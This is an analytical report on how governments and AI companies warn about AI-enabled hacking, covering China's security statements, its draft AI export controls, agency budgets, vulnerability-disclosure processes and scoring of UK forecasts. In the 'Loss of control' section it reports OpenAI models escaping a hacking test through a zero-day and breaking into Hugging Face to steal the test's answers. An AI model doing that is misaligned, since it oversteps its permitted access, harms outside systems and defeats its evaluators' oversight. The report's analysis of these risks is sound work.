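1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism.
2. Cyber attack and defence. AI makes it faster to find flaws and write malware.
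3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign spies use AI to gather data, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Technological monopoly. Certain countries restrict exports and build closed systems in the name of national security.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and biased data cause harm that the law is slow to address.
6. War. Chen gives the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as an example of AI moving to a central role.

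Under the second heading, he named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk, automatically link them into a route through a network and complete complex hacking tasks. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. But *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) points out that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

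"Political security" chiefly means the Communist Party's hold on power. The Party's security doctrine treats it as the foundation of all other security, so a Chinese security minister would put it first in almost any list, and we can infer little from its position about how much hacking worries Chen. But its inclusion does show that the ministry counts unwelcome political speech among the dangers of AI, and that new powers to control those dangers could also be used to censor.

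It is also easy to read too much into the word "disruptive" in the phrase that foreign newspapers picked out. The wording is partly a matter of style, because in Chinese each of the six headings opens with a word of the same form, such as "systemic", "disruptive" or "structural".

Chen's claim about the models' abilities is well supported, although the public evidence comes from Britain. In the spring, AISI ran GPT-5.5 on the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to take over. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, but did better than Mythos Preview on some shorter tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI tested the ordinary GPT-5.5, not the version Chen named.

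He went beyond the evidence when he wrote that cybersecurity was entering a phase of "fully automated attack and defense". People still chose the targets in the best-documented attacks up to then. Like the Five Eyes agencies in June, he cited no incident and gave no probability or date that would let readers test his claim.

Chen also left out China's own hacking. Martin notes that his news organisation reported earlier in the year on leaked documents that appeared to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and perhaps for training AI to help. The NSA's cybersecurity director made the same kind of omission in June, so it is no more a reason to discount Chen's warning than the director's.

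China's AI companies stand to gain from parts of the article. Its advice to keep state secrets out of foreign chatbots is sensible security, but it also sends people to Chinese products. Western governments have done much the same. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds.

Chen's article appeared the day before China's annual National Cybersecurity Week opened, and officials had been promoting the event since at least 1 September. A minister writing about AI and hacking would probably have chosen that time anyway. The date can look suspicious because the article also came out five days after the American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying models, and less than two weeks before a White House state dinner for Xi Jinping.

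### Loss of control

The internet regulator had made a similar case two weeks earlier. Wang Lihong, an official in its cybersecurity bureau, said that some frontier models had become so good at finding vulnerabilities that defences built around patching were no longer adequate, as CCTV News reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). She also warned about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in China early in the year. It can run commands with full access to its owner's computer, so an attacker who takes control of the agent also controls the computer.

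Wang spoke of models escaping from tests at several large technology companies. In the most striking case, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, used a zero-day in another company's software to reach the internet during a hacking test. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold the test's answers, and broke into its systems to get them. In *AI对网络安全的“双刃剑”效应日益凸显*, an analysis for Xinhua, Wu (2026) used this case to argue that AI can now find problems and act faster than people can check and restrain it.

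Wu gave the Chinese public a fairly balanced account. She reported that Apple had credited AI tools with finding several of the flaws fixed in an unusually large security update, but had also limited how many flaws each researcher could report because AI was producing so many false reports. Her sources included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the *Financial Times* and the British and American governments, but no Chinese laboratory.

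On 14 September the regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which identifies loss of control as a core risk. The framework is guidance, not law, but China already requires companies to pass a security review and register before they offer AI services to the public.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a more strongly worded essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

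The essay describes a different danger from the British and American warnings, because no government directs an escaping model. The two dangers overlap because a model needs hacking skills to escape, as the case of OpenAI's models showed. *Qiushi* is written for Party officials, which makes the essay harder to dismiss as a show for foreigners, though the journal's editors know that foreigners read it. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything. China's economic planning agency said the same month that the country would speed up AI legislation, and the text of those laws will be better evidence of how seriously the government takes the problem.

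### The draft export controls

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) sets out the commerce ministry's explanation. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) describes the technical thresholds.

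| Treatment | What the draft covers in AI |
|---|---|
| Banned | Technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and vary it; large models trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work |
| Restricted: needs a licence | AI-assisted vulnerability discovery; large models trained on "important data"; the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten; some agent, chip and computing-cluster technology |
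| Restricted, but with an automatic licence or similar shortcut | Open-source releases; running a restricted model in the company's own cloud abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface |

A program that varies malicious code rewrites it so that antivirus software, which looks for familiar patterns, no longer recognises it. The ministry said such technology could help people attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems or get round national defences, and would be dangerous in the hands of terrorists or other non-state groups. It also said the measures would help keep AI under human control.

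The ministries took comments until 15 November. The bans and licences apply only once the ministries issue the final list, but a registration requirement took effect at once. Under Announcement No. 48 (2026), a company must register with the commerce ministry before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The company has to say who will receive the technology, for what purpose and at what price. The requirement also applies to deals that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

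### Did the draft cost China anything?

Banning the export of malware generators is weak evidence that a government takes the danger seriously, because few companies sell them openly and little trade is lost. Requiring export licences for vulnerability-discovery tools is stronger evidence, because security companies have legitimate foreign customers for these tools and could lose sales.

Restricting open-weight models would have hurt Chinese companies, which have used them to win users all over the world. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers expected Beijing to have to weigh the security risks of these models against its innovation strategy. The October draft mostly favours innovation. Its controls don't cover models that are already public, and a company that wants to publish a new one can expect a licence almost as soon as it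 applies. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes) reports that China proposed the controls as the GLM-5.3 weights became public.

The clearest case was Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, less than three weeks after the ministries proposed controlling the export of AI hacking tools and while they were still taking comments. The model has about three trillion parameters, well over the threshold, and only Moonshot's own decision had kept hacking material out of its training. It was the most capable hacking model that anyone could download, inside or outside China.

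The draft is weak evidence that Beijing believes in the danger, because a government that did not believe in it would have lost little by publishing the same text. But the draft lists AI-driven malware generation as something Chinese companies might export. The ministries thereby accept that Chinese developers have this technology or may soon have it, which is awkward because Chinese officials usually speak of AI hacking as something foreigners do.

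### The draft as a tool of competition

Much of the draft export control list makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China than as a defence against hacking, since it covers solar panels and gene therapy. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the revision was needed to protect national security and stop core technologies from leaving the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked the proposal to competition with Washington.

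The thresholds for large models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The top-ten threshold ranks a model against its competitors worldwide and doesn't measure the harm it can do. The computing threshold is more plausibly a safety measure. President Biden used the same figure, 10²⁶ calculations, in a 2023 order that required American companies to report on their largest models.

Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent that Chinese developers launched in the spring of 2025. The company moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the sale in April 2026, although nobody had accused Manus of being a hacking tool. In August, Manus announced that the deal was off. Under the October rule, a company in Manus's position would have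 to register before a foreign buyer took control.

The American order of June stopped foreigners from using models that ran on Anthropic's own computers, where the company could watch for misuse. The Chinese draft, by contrast, lets foreigners use hosted models and download open ones, but makes it harder to buy the companies and the know-how behind the models. The draft would do little to stop a criminal from attacking a hospital, but much more to stop an American company from buying another company like Manus.

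In September Chen criticised countries that restrict technology in the name of national security. A month later the commerce ministry gave national security as a reason for its own restrictions. It said the draft did not target any country and that it had revised the list regularly since 2001, much as American officials describe their chip controls as narrow and routine. Both governments may have real security concerns. If Chinese officials treat a commercial benefit as proof that American restrictions are made in bad faith, to be consistent they would have to judge their own restrictions the same way.

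### The attack on the time service

China made its most detailed recent accusation against the United States before the alarm over Mythos. On 19 October 2025, the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. Telephone networks, power grids, banks and satellites use the centre's time signal to synchronise their systems, and a small error in it could disrupt all of them.

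According to the ministry, the operation had three stages. From March 2022, the NSA exploited a flaw in a foreign smartphone brand's messaging service to take data from employees' phones. From April 2023, it used stolen passwords to get into the centre's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024, it used 42 hacking tools against the internal network and tried to reach the system that distributes the time signal.

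The ministry's public statement gave little evidence, but China's national computer emergency response team also published a technical report. Its analysts described the main tools and said that one worked in the same way as DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, and shared much of its code. The similarity is some evidence of NSA involvement, but other hackers have been able to study and adapt DanderSpritz since 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put it on the internet along with the exploit that the WannaCry ransomware later used.

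American officials neither confirmed nor denied the accusation. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) reports that Lin Jian, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, complained in August 2026 that Washington had not responded to this or similar cases. The silence is weak evidence of guilt, because intelligence agencies rarely discuss their operations whether or not an accusation is true. The accusation is still plausible, because breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job and a national time service would be an obvious target for an agency preparing for a conflict.

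Lin said the United States was carrying out "cyber pre-positioning for large-scale sabotage in the future". American agencies say the same about Volt Typhoon. Both sides inferred a plan for sabotage largely from the choice of target. Anyone who accepts that reasoning about an American water company also has to take it seriously about a Chinese timekeeping system.

Although nothing in the ministry's account required AI, the account is evidence, like the QTFY and Volt Typhoon cases, that governments attack each other's infrastructure. That is a reason to expect them to use any tool that makes such attacks easier.

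### New rules at the United Nations

Xinhua reported that when Mao Ning called for new UN rules in November, she also said Britain's accusations damaged its credibility as a partner in governing AI. She did not propose a specific rule or a way to check whether governments complied.

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that states should not knowingly damage other countries' critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The UN General Assembly then called on all states to follow the group's recommendations, which are voluntary. Each government now says that the other has been preparing to do such damage, so a new agreement would need some means of verification to achieve more than the 2015 one. Verification would be more difficult than it is for missiles, which inspectors can count, because they cannot easily see what an intelligence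 agency does with a model on its own computers.

Beijing has good reasons to prefer the UN even if nobody can enforce the rules. It has many allies there, and a long negotiation would let it, like any other state with hackers, appear cooperative without changing what its hackers do. China has also built a forum where it has more influence, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it first proposed in 2025. Xie and Huang report that the October draft promises members easier access to controlled technology for joint projects. Washington similarly plans to share the best models with "trusted partners".

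### What agreement between rivals proves

The Chinese security minister and the NSA both say that AI can find and exploit flaws at scale. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either statement alone, but how much stronger depends on where they got their information and what each would gain from a false alarm.

Adding Beijing to the earlier Bayesian example shows the difference. The reader still starts with a 30 per cent belief that the risk is real. The NSA and Beijing would each warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were real, and the NSA would warn with probability 0.6 if it were not. The table gives the reader's belief after both warnings, under three assumptions about Beijing.

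| Assumption about Beijing | Belief after both warnings |
|---|---|
| It relies on the same source as the NSA, so its warning adds nothing | 39% |
| It reached its view independently, but also gains from alarm and would warn falsely with probability 0.6 | 49% |
| It reached its view independently and would prefer to deny the danger, so it would warn falsely with probability only 0.2 | 74% |

For example, the calculation for the last row is (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 74%.

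The last row has some merit. Chen named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as the models that mark a new era, which conceded that American companies had led the way. That concession does not suit a government that wants the world to admire Chinese AI. Beijing could instead have called Anthropic's claims marketing, as some Western critics did.

But an American threat can also be useful to a security ministry. It supports Chen's case against foreign AI products and makes American complaints about Chinese hackers look hypocritical. His ministry therefore has an interest in raising alarm similar to the NSA's, which makes the middle row more realistic than the last row.

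Shared sources are a worse problem. Because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Chinese officials probably learned about it mainly from the company's announcements, press reports and AISI's tests. American and British officials relied partly on the same sources. Chinese intelligence may have better information, but Chen did not publish any. If Anthropic had exaggerated, all three governments could have repeated the error and appeared to confirm it independently.

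Chinese officials also choose which Western evidence to believe. Wang cited the dangers of frontier models and, in the same remarks, accused certain countries of using "untrue" test reports to smear other countries' AI, without saying which reports she meant. Some of the public evidence that American models are dangerous comes from British testers who also test Chinese models. If their methods are sound enough to support Chen's claims about Mythos, Beijing needs a specific reason to reject their findings about Kimi.

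More independent Chinese evidence comes from Moonshot, which measured K3.1 Pro's hacking ability with its own test rather than relying on Anthropic's claims. Other laboratories can check the model because its weights are public. Moonshot may have wanted to advertise a powerful model, but its figures also showed that its precautions had achieved little.

The two governments agree only on what AI can do. They have not agreed that attacks have increased, that the worst will come within months, or that China is the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure, and they contradict each other on who is responsible.

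Each government would be more convincing if it published detailed warnings about its own country's models. Washington came close in June when it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which hurt an American company. Beijing's nearest equivalent is the October list, in which it treated Chinese hacking technology as dangerous enough to control but barely restricted the open-weight models.

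## Do agencies and AI companies gain from alarm for reasons unrelated to China?

People with no interest in China can also benefit from alarm about AI hacking. An agency may want a bigger budget, an AI company may want customers, and an executive whose network has just been hacked may want something to blame. Outsiders can check for some of these motives by comparing the dates of warnings and funding decisions, and by looking at who supplied the evidence.

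### Money for British agencies

The British government announced £130 million of new spending alongside the NCSC's November review. It will spend £70 million on the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV), which will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The other £60 million pays for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. Martin reports that the NCSC will supply the platform and threat information, while security companies and open-source developers build agents to work inside organisations.

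GCHQ was planning Cyber Shield before the Five Eyes agencies issued their June statement. Its director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in a lecture on 27 May that GCHQ had developed the blueprint over the previous few months. The NCSC published a fuller plan on 7 July, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. The £130 million came in November, on the same day as the review's forecasts for 2028. Ministers must have agreed to the money beforehand, so the review cannot have been the reason. But the money is for a "first phase", which implies a second, and a frightening forecast will help when the agency asks for more.

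A warning and new funding also coincided in April, when Horne told a conference in Glasgow that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and the government announced a £90 million package the same day. That rate had held fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), so a sudden rise in incidents does not explain the timing. The minister promised support for small and medium-sized businesses and "priority areas" in the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, so much of the money may never reach the NCSC.

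The £130 million is under 1 per cent of the £14.7 billion that the government estimates cyber attacks cost British organisations each year. It is uncertain whether the programmes will prevent even £130 million in losses. Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that their success depends on execution as well as technology.

### CISA's cuts

The US government was shrinking CISA, one of the agencies that issued the warnings, when they came out. CISA had about 3,400 staff before President Trump's second term and about 2,200 in June 2026, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026). MeriTalk (2026) gives 3,300 and 2,389, so the agency lost between 28 and 35 per cent of its staff, depending on the source.

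In early April, days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump proposed cutting the agency again. His budget documents gave the cut as both $707 million and $361 million, perhaps because they used different starting points, according to CyberScoop. The trade site Cybersecurity Dive reports a cut of $386 million and 867 positions, 301 of them already vacant. One proposed saving would reduce penetration tests, in which a friendly team tries to break into an organisation's network, by about 60 per cent. Infrastructure operators such as hospitals would get some 240 fewer tests, leaving about 160.

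The administration then partly changed course, but alarm about Mythos did not start the change. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, had said in March that he wanted to hire 300 people. In June Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, raised that number to 600, and the White House budget director said he was willing to work with him, CyberScoop reported. The House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* would still give CISA only $2.4 billion. The agency had about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2025, judging by the figures in SC Media's *House OKs Homeland Security spending legislation*. The committee set aside $31 million of the new money for hiring people to counter "foreign adversaries, such as China", which shows how hard it is to separate an agency's budget from the rivalry.

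CISA's experience suggests that frightening people about AI is not a reliable way to get money. On 2 November, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) quoted Mark Montgomery, a think-tank expert, who saw "no appetite" at the White House even to mention the agency to Trump. Trump resents its former director's defence of the 2020 election. About a week later, however, he nominated a director, the security chief of Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government contracts. CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

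Cuts can also give an agency more reason to raise the alarm. In September Andersen warned of "the worst that could happen" and told reporters the same day that CISA needed more staff (Smalley's *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (2026)). About 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. Politicians also cite the danger when arguing that CISA needs more staff. Six days before the Five Eyes statement, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the cuts left the country exposed to attackers with AI tools (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026)).

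A desire for bigger budgets is a more plausible motive for Andersen's September remarks than for the June statement, in which the agencies asked companies to spend money on their own networks and requested none for themselves. Outsiders cannot check for this motive at the NSA in the same way, because its budget is classified.

### Evidence from the companies

Much of the public evidence behind the alarm began with companies that sell AI models, security services or both.

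| Claim | Who held the evidence | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos finds and exploits serious flaws | Anthropic | Patched flaws, and tests by AISI |
| Chinese state hackers ran attacks with Claude in 2025 | Anthropic | Almost nothing about who the hackers were |
| Criminals developed a zero-day exploit with AI | Google | Google's description of the code |
| Chinese companies copied American models | Probably the American companies whose models answered the queries | The allegations, but not the account records |
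| AI has made discoveries that affect some cryptography in use | Several AI companies | Nothing, because the discoveries are unpublished |

Governments have evidence of their own, including AISI's tests, the NCSC's incident records and Project DROMOS, the trial on British government networks. But some agencies had less access and expertise than others. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA did not get initial access to Mythos when other agencies did, and that it never replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025. Less than a month after that article, Andersen signed a statement about what frontier models would soon do.

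Companies and agencies were especially closely aligned in December. Anthropic published its research on lattice cryptography on a Monday, after sharing research with the US government, and the agencies issued their encryption statement that Wednesday. The same day, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, said they "strongly support" following the government's guidance, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Several of them sell cloud or security services that customers may buy as they replace their encryption. But they also have a lot of their own encryption to replace, so the advice will cost them money too.

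Agencies can hardly avoid relying on AI companies, because only the companies can see what people ask their models to do. But the companies choose which cases to report. If an agency repeats a company's report and the company then cites the agency, readers may count one observation as two. The British plan for Cyber Shield makes the relationship closer, since the NCSC has invited frontier AI companies to collaborate. Some of the companies that describe the danger may end up selling the government defences against it.

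### Is the danger a sales pitch?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is extremely good. A bank may conclude that a model able to break into an operating system can also repair the bank's software, and investors may draw a similar conclusion. This commercial logic underlies Schneier's charge that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, was a public relations move.

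Critics accused OpenAI of hype in February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards, saying it feared that people would misuse it. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode doesn't show whether OpenAI had been advertising or had sincerely overestimated the danger.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that, out of caution, it gave up general sales of Mythos Preview and offered its partners up to $100 million of free use. Talk of danger also invites regulation, and in June the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for more than two weeks. If the warnings were a publicity campaign, the shutdown made it an expensive one, although Anthropic may not have expected the order. The free use may have cost Anthropic less than $100 million,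 because list prices are higher than the seller's cost of providing the service. Limiting sales also loses a company little revenue if it doesn't have enough computers to serve every customer.

Anthropic's emphasis has also shifted with its interests. When it introduced Mythos Preview in April, it stressed how far the model went beyond earlier ones. In June, when it wanted the government to let it restore Fable 5, it stressed that weaker models could find the same flaws. Both statements can be true, since they concern different tasks, but a reader who saw only one would get a one-sided view.

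Outside tests support Anthropic's main claim about exploiting flaws, so critics who call the claim marketing are wrong if they mean that the company made up the ability. Checks on how Anthropic presents its discoveries have had more mixed results. Outsiders could not verify its total of "thousands" of flaws, and curl's maintainers confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in their program.

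In December Anthropic encouraged independent cryptographers to review its lattice research. According to ABC News, they concluded that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and "vastly more computation" than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Anthropic also played down its own result, and a company interested only in frightening people would have had little reason to do that or to seek the review.

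### Who gets the blame

Suppose the hospital had left its remote-access server unpatched for a year. After a break-in, its board would rather blame an unprecedented AI attack than tell patients that nobody had installed a routine update. Software makers and ministers can use the same excuse.

The NCSC argued against that excuse in its review, writing that AI "did not create these cybersecurity weaknesses" and was exposing years of technical debt, meaning shortcuts and postponed repairs that make a system harder to protect later. Horne criticised organisations for keeping unsupported systems running and delaying upgrades to save money. The NCSC's blog post *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) had already told organisations that many of the coming patches would address decades of such debt. In September Andersen similarly admitted to "a lot of really bad decisions over the last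 decades". Officials would not make these statements if they wanted to blame AI.

The NCSC still put "AI-powered attacks" in the headline of its press notice and "tech on the cheap" in the summary underneath. Mentioning AI was a way to get attention for advice that organisations had ignored for years. Stressing old systems can also suit the government, because the blame then falls on organisations that failed to patch them rather than on ministers who did not require it.

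The NCSC wanted policy changes to make technology more secure before the alarm over Mythos. In 2025 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that the industry knew how to build secure products but had too little commercial incentive to do so. The agency publicly called for a strategic policy agenda that year, after efforts to deal with insecure technology had stalled. According to Martin, the government has since announced a consultation on whether to make technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Alarm about AI strengthens the case for such a law, which would affect American and British software companies as well as Chinese ones.

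Urging haste also carries a risk for the agencies. ABC News reported that US officials have attributed recent technology outages to the push to fix vulnerabilities. A hospital whose systems fail after a rushed update may blame the agency that told it to hurry.

### When spies urge people to patch

GCHQ and the NSA lose some of their access to foreign networks when people install updates, so their public advice to patch may go against their own interest. How much access they lose depends partly on which flaws they keep secret.

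Both governments have a procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The American one is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" are the competing interests of different parts of the government. Under the rules that the White House published in November 2017, it works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
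2. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. It includes the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the Treasury and the Commerce Department.
4. If the government keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The officials weigh how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, what damage it could do and how valuable it is for intelligence.

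GCHQ published Britain's procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret in November 2018. The starting presumption is that telling the software's maker is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, examines each flaw, and a board with members from other departments considers any that the panel wants to keep secret. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process, which gives the defensive side of GCHQ strong influence.

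Both procedures have gaps. The American rules exempt from review some flaws that the government obtained under confidentiality agreements with companies or foreign partners. The British rules exempt flaws in products that their makers no longer support, because nobody would write a patch. GCHQ could therefore keep secret a flaw in an unsupported version of Windows without a review, even while the NCSC was urging hospitals to stop using that version.

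The NSA has kept some software flaws secret and disclosed others. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used the flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years, and it warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the exploit. In January 2020, it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates and publicly took credit. The US government reported disclosing 39 flaws through its review process in fiscal 2023, but it did not say how many it kept secret.

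AI could overwhelm a procedure designed for a few dozen flaws. If an agency's models find hundreds a month, the board will either need much longer or examine each one less carefully. NERV raises a related problem in Britain. It will search the country's networks on behalf of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, and any unknown flaw it finds in common software could also be useful for spying abroad. (China gives its government early knowledge in another way. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them.)

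Advice to patch may hinder the agencies' own hacking less than it seems, because most of it concerns flaws that software makers have already fixed. An agency that holds zero-days, which are flaws the makers don't yet know about, can still use them after the public installs updates, while a rival that relies on known flaws loses much of its access. Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into American telecommunications networks, succeeded with known flaws, so better patching could even give the NSA a relative advantage.

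The agencies also defend their own countries' networks. If an update ends the NSA's access to one foreign ministry but protects five American power companies, recommending it may still be in the agency's interest. The agencies' advice to install updates is some evidence that they sincerely think unpatched systems are dangerous. But they gave the same advice long before AI could write an exploit, so it barely supports the June claim that AI will transform hacking within months.

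## Have earlier government warnings proved right?

The NCSC made about fourteen main forecasts about AI and hacking in 2024 and 2025. By late 2026, seven had proved right, two wrong and five too vague to score. In both wrong forecasts, the agency underestimated what attackers would soon do with AI. Among older government warnings, the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons was badly wrong, while the forecast of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was right, although many governments doubted it.

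### Scoring the NCSC

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which the NCSC published in January 2024, covers about two years. The NCSC's May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, covers the period to 2027. Both use the probability yardstick. In the table, "borne out" means events matched the forecast, even if AI's contribution is unknown.

| Year | Forecast | Probability given | Score | Reason |
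|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Too vague | No measure given, and official counts disagree |
| 2024 | The threat will come from improvements to existing methods | None | Borne out | The NCSC, OpenAI and Google all saw familiar methods in 2025 |
| 2024 | AI will make research on victims and deceptive emails more effective | Almost certain | Borne out | AI-written emails did as well as an expert's in a test |
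| 2024 | More advanced uses will appear before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out | The first well-documented attacks run largely by AI came in the second half of 2025 |
| 2024 | Only groups with good training data, money and expertise will make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | Not borne out | A criminal did so with a commercial model |
| 2024 | AI will contribute to ransomware | Likely | Too vague | Almost any use would count as a contribution |
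| 2024 | Criminals will be able to get improved AI-enabled tools | Almost certain | Borne out | By 2025 a criminal was selling ransomware built with Claude for $400 to $1,200 |
| 2025 | Threats will become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Too vague | No measure given, and official counts disagree |
| 2025 | The most significant development will be AI that helps find and exploit flaws | Highly likely | Borne out | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eleven months later |
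| 2025 | Attacks on unpatched systems will increase | Almost certain | Borne out | Exploitation rose in 2026, mainly through flaws that had patches |
| 2025 | Skilled hackers will use AI automation to avoid detection and reach more targets | Highly likely | Borne out | Russian hackers' agents rewrote malware until security products missed it |
| 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will appear by 2027 | Unlikely | Not borne out | Google found one in November 2026 |
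| 2025 | Only highly capable states will harness AI's full potential | None | Too vague | Nobody can say what AI's full potential is |
| 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences do not improve | Realistic possibility | Too vague | No measure, and the condition gives the NCSC a way out |

The NCSC was right about how attackers would use AI at first. Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, called the change "evolutionary not revolutionary" in January 2024, as Greenberg reported in *NCSC Warns Ransomware Threat to Rise with AI*. In October 2025 the agency still found that hostile states were using AI to work more efficiently and had not yet used it for novel attacks, according to Computer Weekly's *China responsible for rising cyber attacks, says NCSC*. Evidence also supports the forecast about deceptive emails. Later in 2024, Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101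 people and found that 54 per cent clicked on the link in messages that AI had researched and written by itself. The rate was the same for a human expert's emails, but only 12 per cent for ordinary spam.

### The forecast that nobody can score

In both years, the NCSC's most prominent forecast was that AI would lead to more attacks and more damage. Ministers repeated it. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, presenting the 2025 assessment, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment" and that AI would increase the frequency and intensity of attacks.

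The NCSC did not say which attacks it would count, so whether its forecasts proved right depends on the measure used. Experts think the best available count comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, according to *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026). The ICO's count set an annual record in 2023, was lower in 2024 and 2025, and then reached a new quarterly record of 1,371 incidents between July and September 2026. By that measure, the 2024 forecast was wrong, while the 2025 forecast is coming true.

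The NCSC's own count of nationally significant incidents gives the opposite result. It rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 a year later, then fell to 80. By that measure, the 2024 forecast was right, but the 2025 forecast is so far proving wrong.

Figures on ransomware also conflict. The ICO received 1,253 reports of it in 2023, 752 in 2024, 620 in 2025 and 321 in the first nine months of 2026. But its count may leave out attacks in which gangs steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything. The security company Sophos, which counts the victims that gangs name on their websites, told Martin that October 2026 was the worst month it had recorded, with more than 1,200 new victims worldwide. About 350 British organisations had appeared on such sites by mid-November, roughly 50 per cent more than the year before. In New Zealand, cyber security incidents also reached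 a two-year high between July and September, according to NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026).

These newer figures suggest attacks did increase in the second half of 2026, but they do not show why. The ICO put most of its new cases in a category called "other". Sophos attributed the October surge mainly to three gangs and mentioned AI as one of several factors behind the broader threat.

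In 2024 the NCSC proposed a way to tell whether it had been right. It wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". This is poor reasoning, because attacks can also increase when a new gang forms or a popular program turns out to have a serious flaw. By the end of the year, the NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but ransomware reports to the ICO fell by 40 per cent that year.

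### Where the NCSC was too cautious

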